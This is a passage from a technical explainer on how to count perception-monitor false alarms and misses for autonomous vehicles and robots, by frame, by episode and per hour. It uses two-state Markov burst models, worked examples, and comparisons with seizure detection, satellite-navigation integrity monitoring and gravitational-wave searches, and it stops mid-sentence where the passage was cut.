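# Counting perception-monitor alarms and misses by frame and by episode

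## What a perception monitor reports, and the units for counting its errors

A perception monitor runs alongside the perception software of a vehicle or robot and judges, during operation, whether that software (or an assumption behind it) is still reliable. Researchers also call this task introspection, self-assessment or integrity monitoring. If the monitor judges the software or assumption unreliable, it raises an alarm. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, list the machine's usual responses: handing control to a less capable but safe system, handing it to a human operator, or shifting to a fail-safe mode. A false alarm therefore interrupts operation unnecessarily, while a missing alarm leaves the machine acting on wrong information about its surroundings.

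Developers usually state both kinds of error per frame, as a percentage of time steps. But perception failures and alarms tend to last for many frames, because fog, glare or a parked van blocking the view lasts longer than a tenth of a second. So you can't tell from the percentage how often the machine will interrupt its work for no reason, or how many hazards will pass without a warning.

### A detector at 10 frames per second

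A car with a forward camera can use an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle it finds. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. The camera forms a digital image, a pre-processing step such as denoising cleans it, the network produces boxes, and a post-processing step deletes boxes that overlap a more probable one. At 10 frames per second, the pipeline runs every tenth of a second. A frame is one such time step, with one sensor input, one perception output and one monitor verdict.

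According to Cheng and colleagues, the detector's output can be wrong in four ways: it can miss an object, report a ghost object, assign the wrong class (a pedestrian becomes a car) or get the size wrong. The monitor in this example has to warn about missed objects. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian from time t onward, and the monitor detects the error only at t + Δ. The car keeps travelling during this detection delay, Δ, and if the delay is too long, even full braking will not prevent a collision. The deadline is the latest moment at which an alarm still allows a safe response.

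Many runtime checks can read the quantity they verify, such as a temperature or a motor speed, but a perception monitor cannot, because no signal in the car shows whether the detector has missed a pedestrian. If such a signal existed, the car would use it for driving. Monitors therefore rely on indirect evidence: a second sensor, knowledge of physics, consistency over time, or the internal activity of the neural network.

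A consistency rule in *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) shows how indirect this is. The tool receives detector output frame by frame, and the rule requires that any object with a confidence above 0.8, away from the image margins, also appeared in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van breaks the rule even when the detector is working perfectly, while a cyclist whom the detector misses in every frame does not break it.

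In testing, true labels are available because people have annotated the recordings or a simulator has kept a list of every object it placed. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a monitor for a lidar (laser-scanner) detector on nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving scenes annotated twice a second. It labelled a frame as an error if at least one annotated road user in the corridor ahead, up to 50 metres away and 5.5 metres to either side, had no matching detection within 3 metres. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) labelled a photograph unsafe if the detector missed any person in it. These labels apply to the whole frame, so a frame with one missed pedestrian counts the same as a frame with four. Three seconds of error frames may be one cyclist missed throughout or several people missed in turn.

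### The confusion table for frames

With a true label and a verdict for every frame, each frame falls into one of four cells.

| | Hazard present | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm on** | hit | false alarm |
| **Alarm off** | miss | correct silence |

Two rates summarise the table. The per-frame false-alarm rate is the share of hazard-free frames on which the alarm is on:

false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences).

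The per-frame miss rate is the share of hazard frames on which the alarm is off:

misses ÷ (misses + hits).

For example, the test set of Yatbaz and colleagues has 6,019 frames, of which 918 are errors. When they set the threshold of their best monitor to catch 95% of the error frames, the false-alarm rate was 0.759. That gives about 872 hits, 46 misses, 3,872 false alarms and 1,229 correct silences. The alarm is on for nearly four frames in five, and more than 80% of those alarm frames are false. They therefore propose the monitor as one signal among several, and advise against using it as an alarm on its own.

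Some papers use other names for these quantities. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) introduced "safety gain" for the hazard that a monitor removes, "residual hazard" for the hazard that remains, and "availability cost" for the performance that the monitor takes away. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on vision-based landing, measures these as shares of images, counting dangerous images that the monitor rejects as safety gain, dangerous images that it accepts as residual hazard, and safe images that it rejects as availability cost. Residual hazard is then the per-frame miss rate, and availability cost is the per-frame false-alarm rate.

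### The same table for episodes

A hazard episode is an unbroken stretch of time in which the condition that the monitor should announce is present. An alarm episode is an unbroken stretch of frames with the alarm on, after any stated merging of short gaps. A run is a whole drive, simulation or task attempt, and it may contain several episodes or none. (Robotics papers often call the run itself an episode.)

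| | Hazard episode | No hazard episode |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | hit: alarm before the deadline | false alarm: an alarm episode that matches no hazard |
| **No alarm in time** | miss | no natural count |

An analyst can fill three of the four cells from a list of hazard episodes and a list of alarm episodes. Each hazard episode is a hit if it got an alarm in time and a miss if it did not, and each alarm episode that matches no hazard is a false alarm. The fourth cell, correct silences, would need a list of occasions with no hazard and no alarm. An hour of such driving could count as one correct silence, or 60, or 3,600, depending on how finely the analyst divides it, and a false-alarm percentage with that count in its denominator would change accordingly.

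Epilepsy research has long had this problem, since algorithms scan brain recordings second by second while doctors count seizures. *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for scoring seizure detectors, avoids every measure that requires a count of true negatives, because in event-based scoring "non-seizure events are ill-defined". It counts false alarms per day instead. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), which adopts this style of scoring, divides the number of false events by the length of the recording.

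The length of the time slice can substantially change a false-alarm percentage. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) evaluated an alarm that predicts when a driver will take over from an assistance system. At the same threshold, its false-alarm rate was 5.3% when counted by short intervals and 10.0% when counted by the longer windows that contain them. Wang and Zhou note that neither figure is a rate per driving hour.

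The hours of operation do not depend on how an analyst divides the time, so false alarms can be reported per hour. This rate is the number of separate alarm episodes that match no hazard, divided by the hours of operation. Hazard episodes can be counted directly, so the episode miss rate is the share of them with no alarm before the deadline.

The number of false alarms per hour doesn't reflect how long each alarm lasts. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), on seizure detection in newborns, points out that a detector that predicts a seizure continuously finds every seizure and may produce only one long false detection. The same could happen with a car's perception monitor that raises an alarm at the start of a drive and never clears it. The per-frame false-alarm rate would show the problem, which is a good reason to publish both numbers.

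### One hour, counted both ways

An hour at 10 frames per second has 36,000 frames. Suppose that the hour contains no hazard and that the monitor has a per-frame false-alarm rate of 1%. The alarm is then on for 360 frames. The number of separate alarms depends on the burst length, meaning the number of consecutive frames that an alarm lasts:

alarm episodes = alarm frames ÷ mean burst length.

A new alarm begins whenever an "on" frame follows an "off" frame. If each frame is independent of the last, this happens 36,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 356 times. If alarms instead last 30 frames on average, the 360 "on" frames form 360 ÷ 30 = 12 alarms.

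| | Independent frames | Alarms of 30 frames on average |
|---|---|---|
| Per-frame false-alarm rate | 1% | 1% |
| Alarm frames in the hour | 360 | 360 |
| Mean length of an alarm | about 0.1 s | 3 s |
| False alarms per hour | 356 | 12 |
| Average time from one alarm to the next | 10 s | 5 min |

Both monitors keep the alarm on for a total of 36 seconds per hour. If the car brakes at every alarm, one monitor causes a twitch every ten seconds and the other causes a three-second slowdown every five minutes.

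Published per-frame figures have the same ambiguity. *LSRE* (2025) tested a detector of hazardous traffic situations on 30 minutes of hazard-free simulated driving and found a false alarm on 8.29% of frames before any filtering over time. That is about two and a half minutes of alarm, which could be one long warning or hundreds of brief ones. According to the paper, too many false alarms may destabilise the planning software, slow the car unnecessarily and lead drivers to disengage. These effects depend on the number and length of the alarms as well as the total alarm time.

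The same is true of misses. If a monitor has a per-frame miss rate of 1% over a hundred hazards of equal length, it may have missed 1% of the frames in each hazard, which is usually harmless, or it may have missed one hazard entirely.

### Who needs which unit

People who train and compare detectors have good reasons to count frames. Dan and colleagues note that scoring sample by sample fits the standard ways of training a model and captures fine detail. Counting frames also yields many data points from little driving. For example, the 6,019 test frames used by Yatbaz and colleagues come from about 50 minutes on the road. It also avoids having to choose rules for joining frames into episodes.

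Alarms interrupt passengers, drivers and operators, so they need a rate per hour. *Deep Learning for EEG Seizure Detection in Preterm Infants* (2021) describes false detections per hour as the number of times a clinician will check the results in vain, and says staff will trust the system only if that number is tolerably low.

Results can look much weaker in this unit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BATON*, built models that use vehicle signals and video to recognise that a driver is about to take over from an assistance system within three seconds. On single time windows, their best model scored 0.514 for area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing scored 0.120. When limited to one false alarm per driving hour, it caught only 28% of the takeovers. These alarms predict a driver's action rather than report a perception failure, but they are counted in the same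 way.

Few monitor tests are long enough to measure such a rate. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counted false-alarm events on 50 minutes of nuScenes driving, which is too short to measure a rate of one false alarm per hour. At one false alarm every two minutes, its best monitor missed about half of the collision episodes. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) reports 0.341 false triggers per minute of ordinary driving, or about 20 per hour, but this figure is very rough because it comes from two triggers in 5.86 minutes.

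Safety arguments need a rate per hazard. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) models accidents as the result of two failures on the same hazard: perception fails to detect it correctly and in time, and the driving policy then fails to cope. Write m for the share of hazards on which perception fails, a for the chance of an accident after such a failure, and b for the chance of an accident after timely detection. The chance of an accident per hazard is

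m × a + (1 − m) × b.

In one of its experiments, a is 0.001 and b is one in a million. The formula then gives about 11 accidents per million hazards if m is 1%, and about 2 if m is 0.1%. A per-frame miss rate cannot replace m because it does not measure how many whole hazards go unannounced.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The counting so far treats the 36,000 frames as fixed, whatever the monitor does. This is true of an open-loop test, which *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines as a test on fixed scenarios in which the model's actions do not affect future states. The monitor runs on a recording, so its alarms don't affect the driving. In a closed-loop test, the alarm reaches the controls, and the frames that follow depend on the response. If the car brakes, it arrives at the crossing later, when the scene is different, and the hazard may end sooner or never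 arise. If low sun set off the alarm and the car stops facing the sun, the alarm may stay on for as long as the car is stopped.

*DriveE2E* (2025) simulates what the car's own sensors see but replays the other road users from real recordings, so they do not react to the car. If a monitor's false alarm makes the car brake, a replayed vehicle behind it will not slow down.

A per-frame rate measured on a recording may not carry over to closed-loop driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop tests score a system in situations an expert driver got into, while closed-loop tests score it in situations it gets itself into. In closed-loop tests, even the number of hazard episodes depends partly on the monitor. Closed-loop studies deal with this by counting against the simulator's record of each run. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), which compares ways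 of choosing where in the image a detector should look, ran each system three times on 155 simulated routes. It counted the episodes in which the car needed to brake but never did, and each separate onset of hard braking that nothing in the simulated world required.

Closed-loop tests can also show whether acting on an alarm helps. *Dual Stress* (2026) reran 85 simulated collisions that its robot-navigation monitor had flagged, this time with full braking from the moment of the alarm. The robot avoided 82 of them. The experiment does not yet compare this with braking at moments without an alarm, so part of the benefit may come from braking itself rather than from the timing of the alarms.

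Responding to an alarm can also do harm. In *MOON* (2026), a simulated robot follows written directions through a building and clears its memory when a monitor signals that it has gone astray. On one of the two test sets, 28.8% of the runs with an alarm would have succeeded without any intervention. The best recovery method rescued 43.7% of the runs that would have failed and ruined 44.7% of those that would have succeeded, which is about 31 rescued and 13 ruined per 100 runs with an alarm. At those rates, it would have ruined more runs than it rescued if more than 49.4% of the runs with an alarm would have succeeded without it. A low false-alarm rate does not guarantee that intervening helps. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robot arms, estimated that intervening on one monitor's alarms would do more harm than good, even though its false-alarm rate was 2.3%.

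## Why perception errors and alarms last for many frames

In the one-hour example, a 1% per-frame false-alarm rate meant either 356 or 12 false alarms, depending on how long each alarm lasted. Errors and alarms usually last for many frames because their causes persist. At 50 km/h and 10 frames per second, a car moves about 1.4 metres between frames, so the network receives almost the same image in consecutive frames and tends to repeat its mistakes.

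### Causes in the scene and the weather

An object that is hard to detect usually stays hard to detect for a while. A parked van hides a pedestrian until the van, the pedestrian or the car has moved far enough, and a dark car stays dark for the whole encounter. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) lists the main influences on perception errors: the object's position relative to the sensors, its properties (lidar and radar work less well on dark or non-reflective surfaces), how much of it other objects hide, and the software's state a moment earlier. None of these normally changes much in a tenth of a second.

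Weather and lighting change more slowly still. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) separate the causes of errors by time scale in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*. A gust of rain, a low sun or an object with low reflectivity affects a sensor for a few seconds, so one error makes another more likely in the next measurement. General weather lasts for minutes or hours, and they treat it as raising or lowering the error rate throughout. Both effects produce clusters of errors in a log.

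An experiment by Yatbaz and colleagues gives indirect evidence that perception errors persist. They trained versions of their lidar monitor to predict errors in future frames, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random error frame above a random error-free one (0.5 is guessing). The score was 0.692 for the current frame, 0.687 for the frame 1.5 seconds ahead and 0.668 for the frame 2.5 seconds ahead. If errors last for seconds, detecting a current error helps predict later ones, and Yatbaz and colleagues note that persistent errors may contribute to the result. But a busy street with many separate, brief errors would also make future errors predictable, so these scores cannot show how long any single error lasted.

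### Causes in the software

Software can lengthen an error after its physical cause has gone. A tracker, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame, is the usual example. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker in a car approaching a stopped vehicle. It keeps a detected object on its list through short gaps in detection and drops it after 9 misses in a row. According to the paper's physical calculation, 5 more misses lead to a crash.

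This rule bridges any gap of up to 8 frames, so brief misses never reach the driving software. It also prolongs ghost objects, because a ghost that the tracker has accepted stays on the list for 8 frames after the detector last reported it. Burst lengths measured before and after the tracker can therefore differ a great deal.

The monitor can also add persistence, because many monitors judge a sliding window of recent frames. The best monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues uses four frames, so consecutive verdicts share three frames. If a monitor averaged T frames of independent noise, the correlation between neighbouring averages would be (T − 1) ÷ T, which is 0.75 for four frames and 0.875 for eight. The Yatbaz monitor is a neural network, so these figures are only a guide. Still, one strange frame stays in its window for four verdicts and can cause a false alarm in all of them.

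### The two-state chain

The simplest model of persistence is the two-state chain. Each frame is either on or off, where "on" can stand for an alarm, a missed object or any other error. After an off frame, the next frame is on with probability a, the entry probability. After an on frame, the next frame is off with probability b, the exit probability. Given the current frame, earlier frames don't affect the next one.

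Over a long time, the chain must enter the on state as often as it leaves it. Entries happen at a rate of (share off) × a per frame and exits at a rate of (share on) × b. Setting these equal gives

share of time on = a ÷ (a + b).

A burst lasts exactly k frames if it continues k − 1 times and then stops, which has probability (1 − b)^(k−1) × b. This is the geometric distribution, and its mean is

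mean burst length = 1 ÷ b.

The next frame is on with probability 1 − b after an on frame and with probability a after an off frame. The difference between these two probabilities is the correlation:

correlation between neighbouring frames = 1 − a − b.

The correlation between frames k steps apart is (1 − a − b)^k. If a + b = 1, the correlation is zero and the frames are independent.

For the monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate and 30-frame alarms, b is 1 ÷ 30, or about 0.033. The formula for the share of time the alarm is on then gives a = b × 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.00034. The correlation between neighbouring frames is 0.97. At 10 frames per second, it falls to 0.71 after one second, 0.36 after three seconds and 0.03 after ten.

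The share of time that the chain is on depends only on the ratio of a to b, so it does not determine the burst length. *Perception error modelling for autonomous driving*, by Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, illustrates this with two objects that a detector finds 50% of the time but that carry "very different risks". The table gives each object a plausible chain at 10 frames per second, where "on" means that the detector misses the object. The last row uses the 14 consecutive misses (9 plus 5) that lead to a crash in the stopped-vehicle example.

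| | Flickering object | Object lost for long stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Entry probability a | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Exit probability b | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Share of frames missed | 50% | 50% |
| Mean gap between detections | 2 frames (0.2 s) | 50 frames (5 s) |
| Correlation between neighbouring frames | 0 | 0.96 |
| Share of gaps that reach 14 frames | 0.01% | 77% |

### Estimating a and b from a log

Both probabilities come from counting transitions in a log:

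a = number of off-to-on transitions ÷ number of off frames

b = number of on-to-off transitions ÷ number of on frames

The last frame of each recording does not count, because no frame follows it. For the one-hour log with 12 alarms, a is 12 ÷ 35,640 and b is 12 ÷ 360, the same values as above. These are the maximum-likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed log most probable.

The precision of each estimate depends on the number of bursts and very little on the number of frames. With 12 bursts in a log of 36,000 frames, the standard error is nearly 30%.

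Short recordings can also bias estimates of burst length. A failure that lasts a minute cannot fit in a 20-second nuScenes scene. Averaging only the completed bursts underestimates burst length, because long bursts are the most likely to run past the end of a recording. Counting transitions avoids this bias if the chain is a good model, because an unfinished burst still adds its frames to the denominator of b.

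The estimates also apply only at the frame rate of the data they were fitted to. A chain fitted to the nuScenes labels, for example, describes half-second steps. A correlation of 0.5 per half-second step corresponds to 0.87 per frame at 10 frames per second, because 0.87 to the fifth power is about 0.5. Using the half-second probabilities unchanged at 10 frames per second would make every burst one-fifth as long as it should be.

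### Perception error models

Simulating a camera or lidar realistically takes a lot of computing power. A perception error model avoids this by taking the simulator's true list of objects, adding errors like those of real perception, and passing the result to the driving software. How well such a test represents real driving depends partly on whether the added errors last as long as real ones.

Some models draw each error independently. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error Models* (2022), the chance of a detection depends on the current state, such as the vehicles' positions and speeds, and the probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities at each step. This captures some persistence, because a distant car stays distant for a while, but it leaves out any lasting cause that is not part of the state. For example, if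 the state does not include the colour of a pedestrian's coat, the model cannot represent repeated misses caused by a dark coat.

In *A Markovian Error Model for False Negatives in DNN-based Perception-Driven Control Systems*, Samal, Walton and colleagues (2023) compared a model with independent errors to a Markov model, in which an error in one frame makes errors in the following frames more likely. They tested both on a drone-control simulator, and the Markov model gave the better estimate of control performance. They explain that a run of misses effectively lowers the rate at which the controller receives new information. For example, if a detector misses 20% of frames independently, the average run of misses lasts 1.25 frames. If the same 20% comes in runs of ten frames, a controller at 10 frames per second repeatedly goes a full second without an update.

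Simulated cars show a similar effect. Piazzoni and colleagues used a two-state Markov chain with hand-picked probabilities to generate missed detections, then ran a simulated car through several traffic scenarios. Safety improved as detections became more frequent and worsened as the longest gap between detections grew, and the length of that gap had the larger effect.

In *PEM*, Piazzoni and colleagues instead estimated the probabilities from driving data. They replayed the 1,000 nuScenes scenes through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and matched each detection to an annotated object no more than 10 metres from it. They divided the area around the car into zones, using 30-degree sectors and 10-metre-wide rings, and the objects into four levels of visibility. They used transition counts to estimate a separate two-state chain for each combination of zone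 and visibility. Because some zones contain few objects, they smoothed each estimate towards those of neighbouring zones, most strongly where data were scarce.

They fitted three versions of the model: camera only, lidar only, and camera, lidar and radar together. In simulation, the car met a jaywalking pedestrian, followed a slower vehicle, or did both, with 500 runs for each combination of scenario and sensors. With the camera only, the car came within 1 metre of the obstacle in 99.2% of the runs with the pedestrian, 61.6% of those with the slower vehicle, and 59.0% of those with both. It never came that close with lidar only or with all three sensors.

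Piazzoni and colleagues trace the pedestrian result to large errors in the pedestrian's estimated position, which kept the driving software from recognising the coming collision. The camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, so the result shouldn't be attributed to long gaps in detection, and the comparison provides little evidence about persistence. Their maps also show detection rates, which determine the ratio of a to b but not the burst length. The model adds errors only to objects that exist, so it produces no ghosts and cannot be used to study the false alarms they cause.

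Control engineers have used the same chain to design controllers that tolerate missed detections. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a continuous-time version, with rates per second instead of probabilities per frame. If misses begin at a rate of α per second and end at a rate of β per second, the detector misses the object for a fraction α ÷ (α + β) of the time, and each run of misses lasts 1 ÷ β seconds on average.

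They tested adaptive cruise control, which follows the car ahead at a set distance. In the mild setting, α is 0.5 and β is 4, so the detector misses the car ahead 11% of the time. In the harsh setting, α is 3, so it misses the car 43% of the time. All four controllers they compared worked in the mild setting behind a car at constant speed. In the harsh setting, behind a car with varying speed, only the controller they designed for the chain kept the following distance stable. The simulations with the others included collisions.

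Yan and colleagues chose these rates rather than fitting them to data. The mean gap is a quarter of a second in both settings, so the harsh setting has more frequent gaps but not longer ones. Under this model, only about one gap in 3,000 lasts longer than two seconds. The controller also still receives an estimate of relative speed during a gap. The tests therefore show that the controller copes with frequent short gaps, but they hardly cover cases where perception loses a car for several seconds.

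The companion paper *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has even shorter gaps. It uses time steps of 0.01 seconds, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3. The formulas give a 40% share of missed steps, a correlation of 0.5 and a mean gap of 3.3 steps, or 33 milliseconds. A camera at 10 frames per second delivers an image every 100 milliseconds, so the average gap would end before the next image arrived.

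### Where the chain fails

A two-state chain gives every burst the same probability of ending in the next frame, however long it has already lasted. Real bursts can have very different causes. A detection score that hovers around the threshold produces bursts of one or two frames, while a blocked view or a dirty lens can produce a failure that lasts for minutes. A log that contains both kinds has more very short bursts and more very long ones than any single chain predicts.

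A histogram of burst lengths shows this. Suppose a ten-hour log contains 120 false alarms, of which 90 last one frame and 30 last 117 frames. The alarm is on for 3,600 of the 360,000 frames, or 1% of the time, and the mean burst length is 30 frames. Counting transitions gives the same a and b as before, but the chain with those values predicts a very different histogram.

| Burst length | Bursts in the log | Bursts the chain predicts |
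|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 90 | 4 |
| 2–10 frames | 0 | 31 |
| 11–30 frames | 0 | 42 |
| 31–100 frames | 0 | 39 |
| More than 100 frames | 30 | 4 |

The problem would show up in the correlation between frames one second apart, which is about 0.89 in the log and 0.71 in the chain, but not in the correlation between neighbouring frames, which is 0.97 in both.

Berk and colleagues offer a more flexible model that an analyst can also use as a test. They give each position in a burst its own probability. Write c₁ for the chance of an error after an error-free frame, c₂ for the chance that a second error follows the first, c₃ for a third, and so on. The share of error-free frames is then

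1 ÷ (1 + c₁ + c₁c₂ + c₁c₂c₃ + …).

If c₁ equals a and all the later values equal 1 − b, the sum reduces to b ÷ (a + b), as in the two-state chain. In the ten-hour log, c₂ is 0.25 because 30 of the 120 bursts reach a second frame. Every value from c₃ to c₁₁₇ is 1, and this rise indicates a mixture of short and long bursts. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, the number of bursts that last at least k frames falls in a straight line if the two-state chain is correct, and flattens out if a few bursts last much longer than the rest.

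*Following the Flow* (2026) measures how long detections and misses last for small objects seen by an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness instead of full images. For each object, the paper turns the detector's output into a sequence of hits and misses, then measures the average unbroken stretch of detection and the longest gap, both as a share of the object's time in view. Compared with an older method, the new detector reduced the standard deviation of the longest gap from 0.28 to 0.15, so fewer objects had unusually long gaps. It also detected 92% of targets instead of 69%, so some of the improvement comes from fewer misses rather than a different spread of misses. These shares don't give durations, so a gap of 0.3 could last a third of a second or half a minute.

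Pooling different scenes produces the same kind of mismatch, even if the frames within each scene are independent. *Target Tracking* (2024), a mathematical study of automotive radar, calculates how often a radar detects a target L times in a row. The detection probability P differs between random layouts of the radar network, so the paper averages P^L over the layouts. The result is larger than averaging P first and then raising that average to the power L.

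The same arithmetic applies to misses. Suppose a detector misses 1% of frames in half of all scenes and 19% in the other half, for an average of 10%. At the average rate, five misses in a row would have a probability of 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. The actual probability is about 1 in 8,000, and nearly all of these runs occur in the scenes with the 19% miss rate.

Fitting a separate chain to each condition, as *PEM* does for zones and visibility, removes some of this error. Berk and colleagues similarly use separate error rates for sun, rain, snow and cloud, weighted by how common each is in the region. But the list of conditions is never complete. *PEM* leaves out weather, and Yan and colleagues note that their rates may vary with weather, traffic and lighting. Dividing the data also leaves fewer bursts for each estimate. Long bursts are the rarest, so a log usually contains the least information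 about them.

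## From a per-frame false-alarm rate to false alarms per hour

As in the one-hour example, the number of alarms is the number of alarm frames divided by the mean burst length. With a per-frame false-alarm rate p and a mean burst length of L frames, the alarm onset rate is therefore

onsets per frame = p ÷ L.

This is plain counting, so it holds whether or not the two-state chain describes the alarms well.

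For an hourly rate it is easier to measure alarms in seconds. If D is the mean duration of an alarm, then

false alarms per hour = 3,600 × p ÷ D.

With p = 1% and D = 3 seconds, the result is 12. (If hazards take up much of the hour, multiply by the hazard-free share of the time.)

The formula can also convert a target for false alarms per hour into a permitted per-frame rate. Suppose a developer will accept one false alarm in ten hours, and alarms last 3 seconds. The alarm may then be on for 3 seconds in 36,000, which is 0.0083% of frames. A developer who wrongly treated every frame at 10 frames per second as independent would allow one alarm frame in 360,000, a limit 30 times stricter. Meeting that limit would require a higher alarm threshold, so the monitor would miss more hazards than the target requires.

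### The chance of at least one false alarm

Some requirements limit the chance P of any false alarm during a single stretch of operation, such as a landing or a junction crossing. If the stretch has N frames, all free of hazards, P is at least p, because the first frame alone sets off an alarm with probability p. P is at most N × p (and never more than 1), because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their chances. P equals p if every stretch has alarms in either all N frames or none, and N × p if no stretch has more than one alarm frame.

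If the frames are independent, the alarm stays off throughout with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

In the two-state chain, the first frame is off with probability 1 − p, and each of the next N − 1 frames stays off with probability 1 − a, where a is the entry probability. This gives

P = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − a)^(N − 1).

When neighbouring frames are positively correlated, a is smaller than p, and P falls below the independent value.

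One minute at 10 frames per second has 600 frames. With p = 1%, the independent formula gives a 1 − 0.99^600, or 99.8%, chance of at least one false alarm in that minute. If alarms last 30 frames on average, a is 0.000337 and the chain gives about 19%, including one percentage point from alarms that are already on when the minute starts.

Over stretches much longer than an alarm, the probability P of at least one new false alarm is close to 1 − e^(−λT), where λ is the number of false alarms per hour and T is the time in hours. This approximation holds only if the rate is steady. Suppose a fleet averages 12 false alarms per hour, but all of them occur in the tenth of its hours that are foggy, at 120 per hour. The formula gives an 18% chance of a new false alarm in a random minute, but the actual chance is about 9% overall and 86% in fog.

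### The effective number of independent samples

The effective number of independent samples is the number of frames that would give the observed P if the frames were independent. Solving the independent formula for it gives

effective number = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − p).

The table applies this to the same minute, with p = 1% throughout.

| Mean alarm length | Chance of at least one false alarm | Effective number of samples |
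|---|---|---|
| Independent frames | 99.8% | 600 |
| 5 frames (0.5 s) | 71% | 122 |
| 30 frames (3 s) | 19% | 21 |
| 300 frames (30 s) | 3% | 3 |
| All 600 frames agree | 1% | 1 |

For the chain with rare alarms, the effective number is roughly 1 + (N − 1) ÷ L, or about one sample per burst length. Other kinds of persistence do not follow this rule, and the number can change with the threshold and the length of the stretch.

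### False-alert budgets in satellite navigation

Aviation routinely has to make this conversion. An aircraft's satellite-navigation receiver can check itself by calculating its position from all the satellites in view, then again with some left out. If the results differ by more than a threshold, it raises an alert. The rules limit false alerts per operation or per hour, but the receiver applies the threshold at every sample. *Evaluating Integrity and Continuity over Time in Advanced RAIM* (Milner, Pervan and colleagues, 2020) uses the "number of effective samples" to link the per-sample rate to the rate over time.

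The usual practice of counting tests by dividing the exposure time by the time constant of the measurement noise gives the wrong number, as Dunik and Orejas (2024) demonstrated in *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* for landing approaches down to 200 feet. The budget for vertical position is 4 false alerts per million 15-second intervals. At one sample per second, the receiver tests its position 15 times in each interval. The noise has a time constant of about 100 seconds, which is how long its correlation takes to fall to 37%, so the usual practice counted the whole interval as a single test.

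Dunik and Orejas simulated the noise instead. In their model, each value is 0.99 times the previous one plus a small random change. At each step they counted the tracks that crossed the threshold and discarded them before the next step. With this simulated noise, the allowed false-alarm probability per test was about five times the value for independent tests.

| Treatment of the 15 tests | Allowed false-alert probability per test | Effective number of tests |
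|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.27 per million | 15 |
| One test, by the time-constant shortcut | 4 per million | 1 |
| Simulated correlation | 1.3 per million | 3 |

The shortcut therefore allows about three times too many false alerts. It fails because a small drop is enough to bring an extreme value back under the threshold before a full time constant has passed. For a threshold with a one-in-a-million chance of being crossed per test, the chance of a first crossing after 100 quiet seconds was about 0.16 in a million. That implies clusters of about six crossings, or six seconds, even though the time constant is 100 seconds. A developer who knows only how long a monitor's score stays correlated can make the same mistake.

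An error in the effective number changes the threshold much less than it changes the alert rate. For a single test statistic, tripling the allowed probability lowers the threshold by about 5%. In Dunik and Orejas's simulations, the largest protection level (the receiver's bound on its own vertical error) was 18.85 metres with the shortcut and 19.17 metres with the corrected probability. The error can therefore be hard to notice in the design even when it multiplies the number of interruptions.

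*Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (Blanch, Walter and colleagues, 2022) uses an upper bound on the effective number instead of simulation. A dangerous position error counts against the receiver only if it lasts longer than the time to alert, the delay the rules allow. Checks spaced one time-to-alert apart cannot miss such an error, so the effective number is at most the exposure time divided by the time to alert. This gives 360 to 450 per hour, or 25 for a 150-second approach. *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM* (Joerger, Racelis and colleagues, 2021) uses 360, for a 10-second time to alert, in the formula for the alert threshold.

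That reasoning applies to undetected errors, which count only if they last. A false alert can begin with a single test, so Blanch and colleagues allow a different effective number for false alerts. If the 0.16 ratio from Dunik and Orejas held for an hour of tests at one per second, the effective number would be about 580, well above 360.

### What a higher frame rate changes

If a monitor's alarms last 3 seconds because the fog or glare does, a faster camera records more frames of each alarm without adding alarms. The table compares this case with independent errors, keeping the per-frame rate at 1%.

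| Frames per second | Alarm frames per hour | False alarms per hour, 3-second alarms | False alarms per hour, independent frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 12 | 71 |
| 10 | 360 | 12 | 356 |
| 30 | 1,080 | 12 | 1,069 |

The same 1% per-frame rate can therefore mean anything from 12 to more than 1,000 false alarms per hour. Per-frame rates measured at different frame rates can be compared as measures of interruption only if they are reported with the mean duration of an alarm in seconds.

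Gravitational-wave searches show the effect at a far higher sampling rate. The LIGO and Virgo detectors record 16,384 samples per second, and search software compares the data at every moment with a template, the signal that a particular pair of merging stars or black holes would produce. Noise alone sometimes matches the template well enough to cross the threshold. In Morrás, Nuño Siles and colleagues (2022), in *The False Alarms induced by Gaussian Noise in Gravitational Wave Detectors*, the simple estimate multiplies the chance per sample by the number of samples per second:

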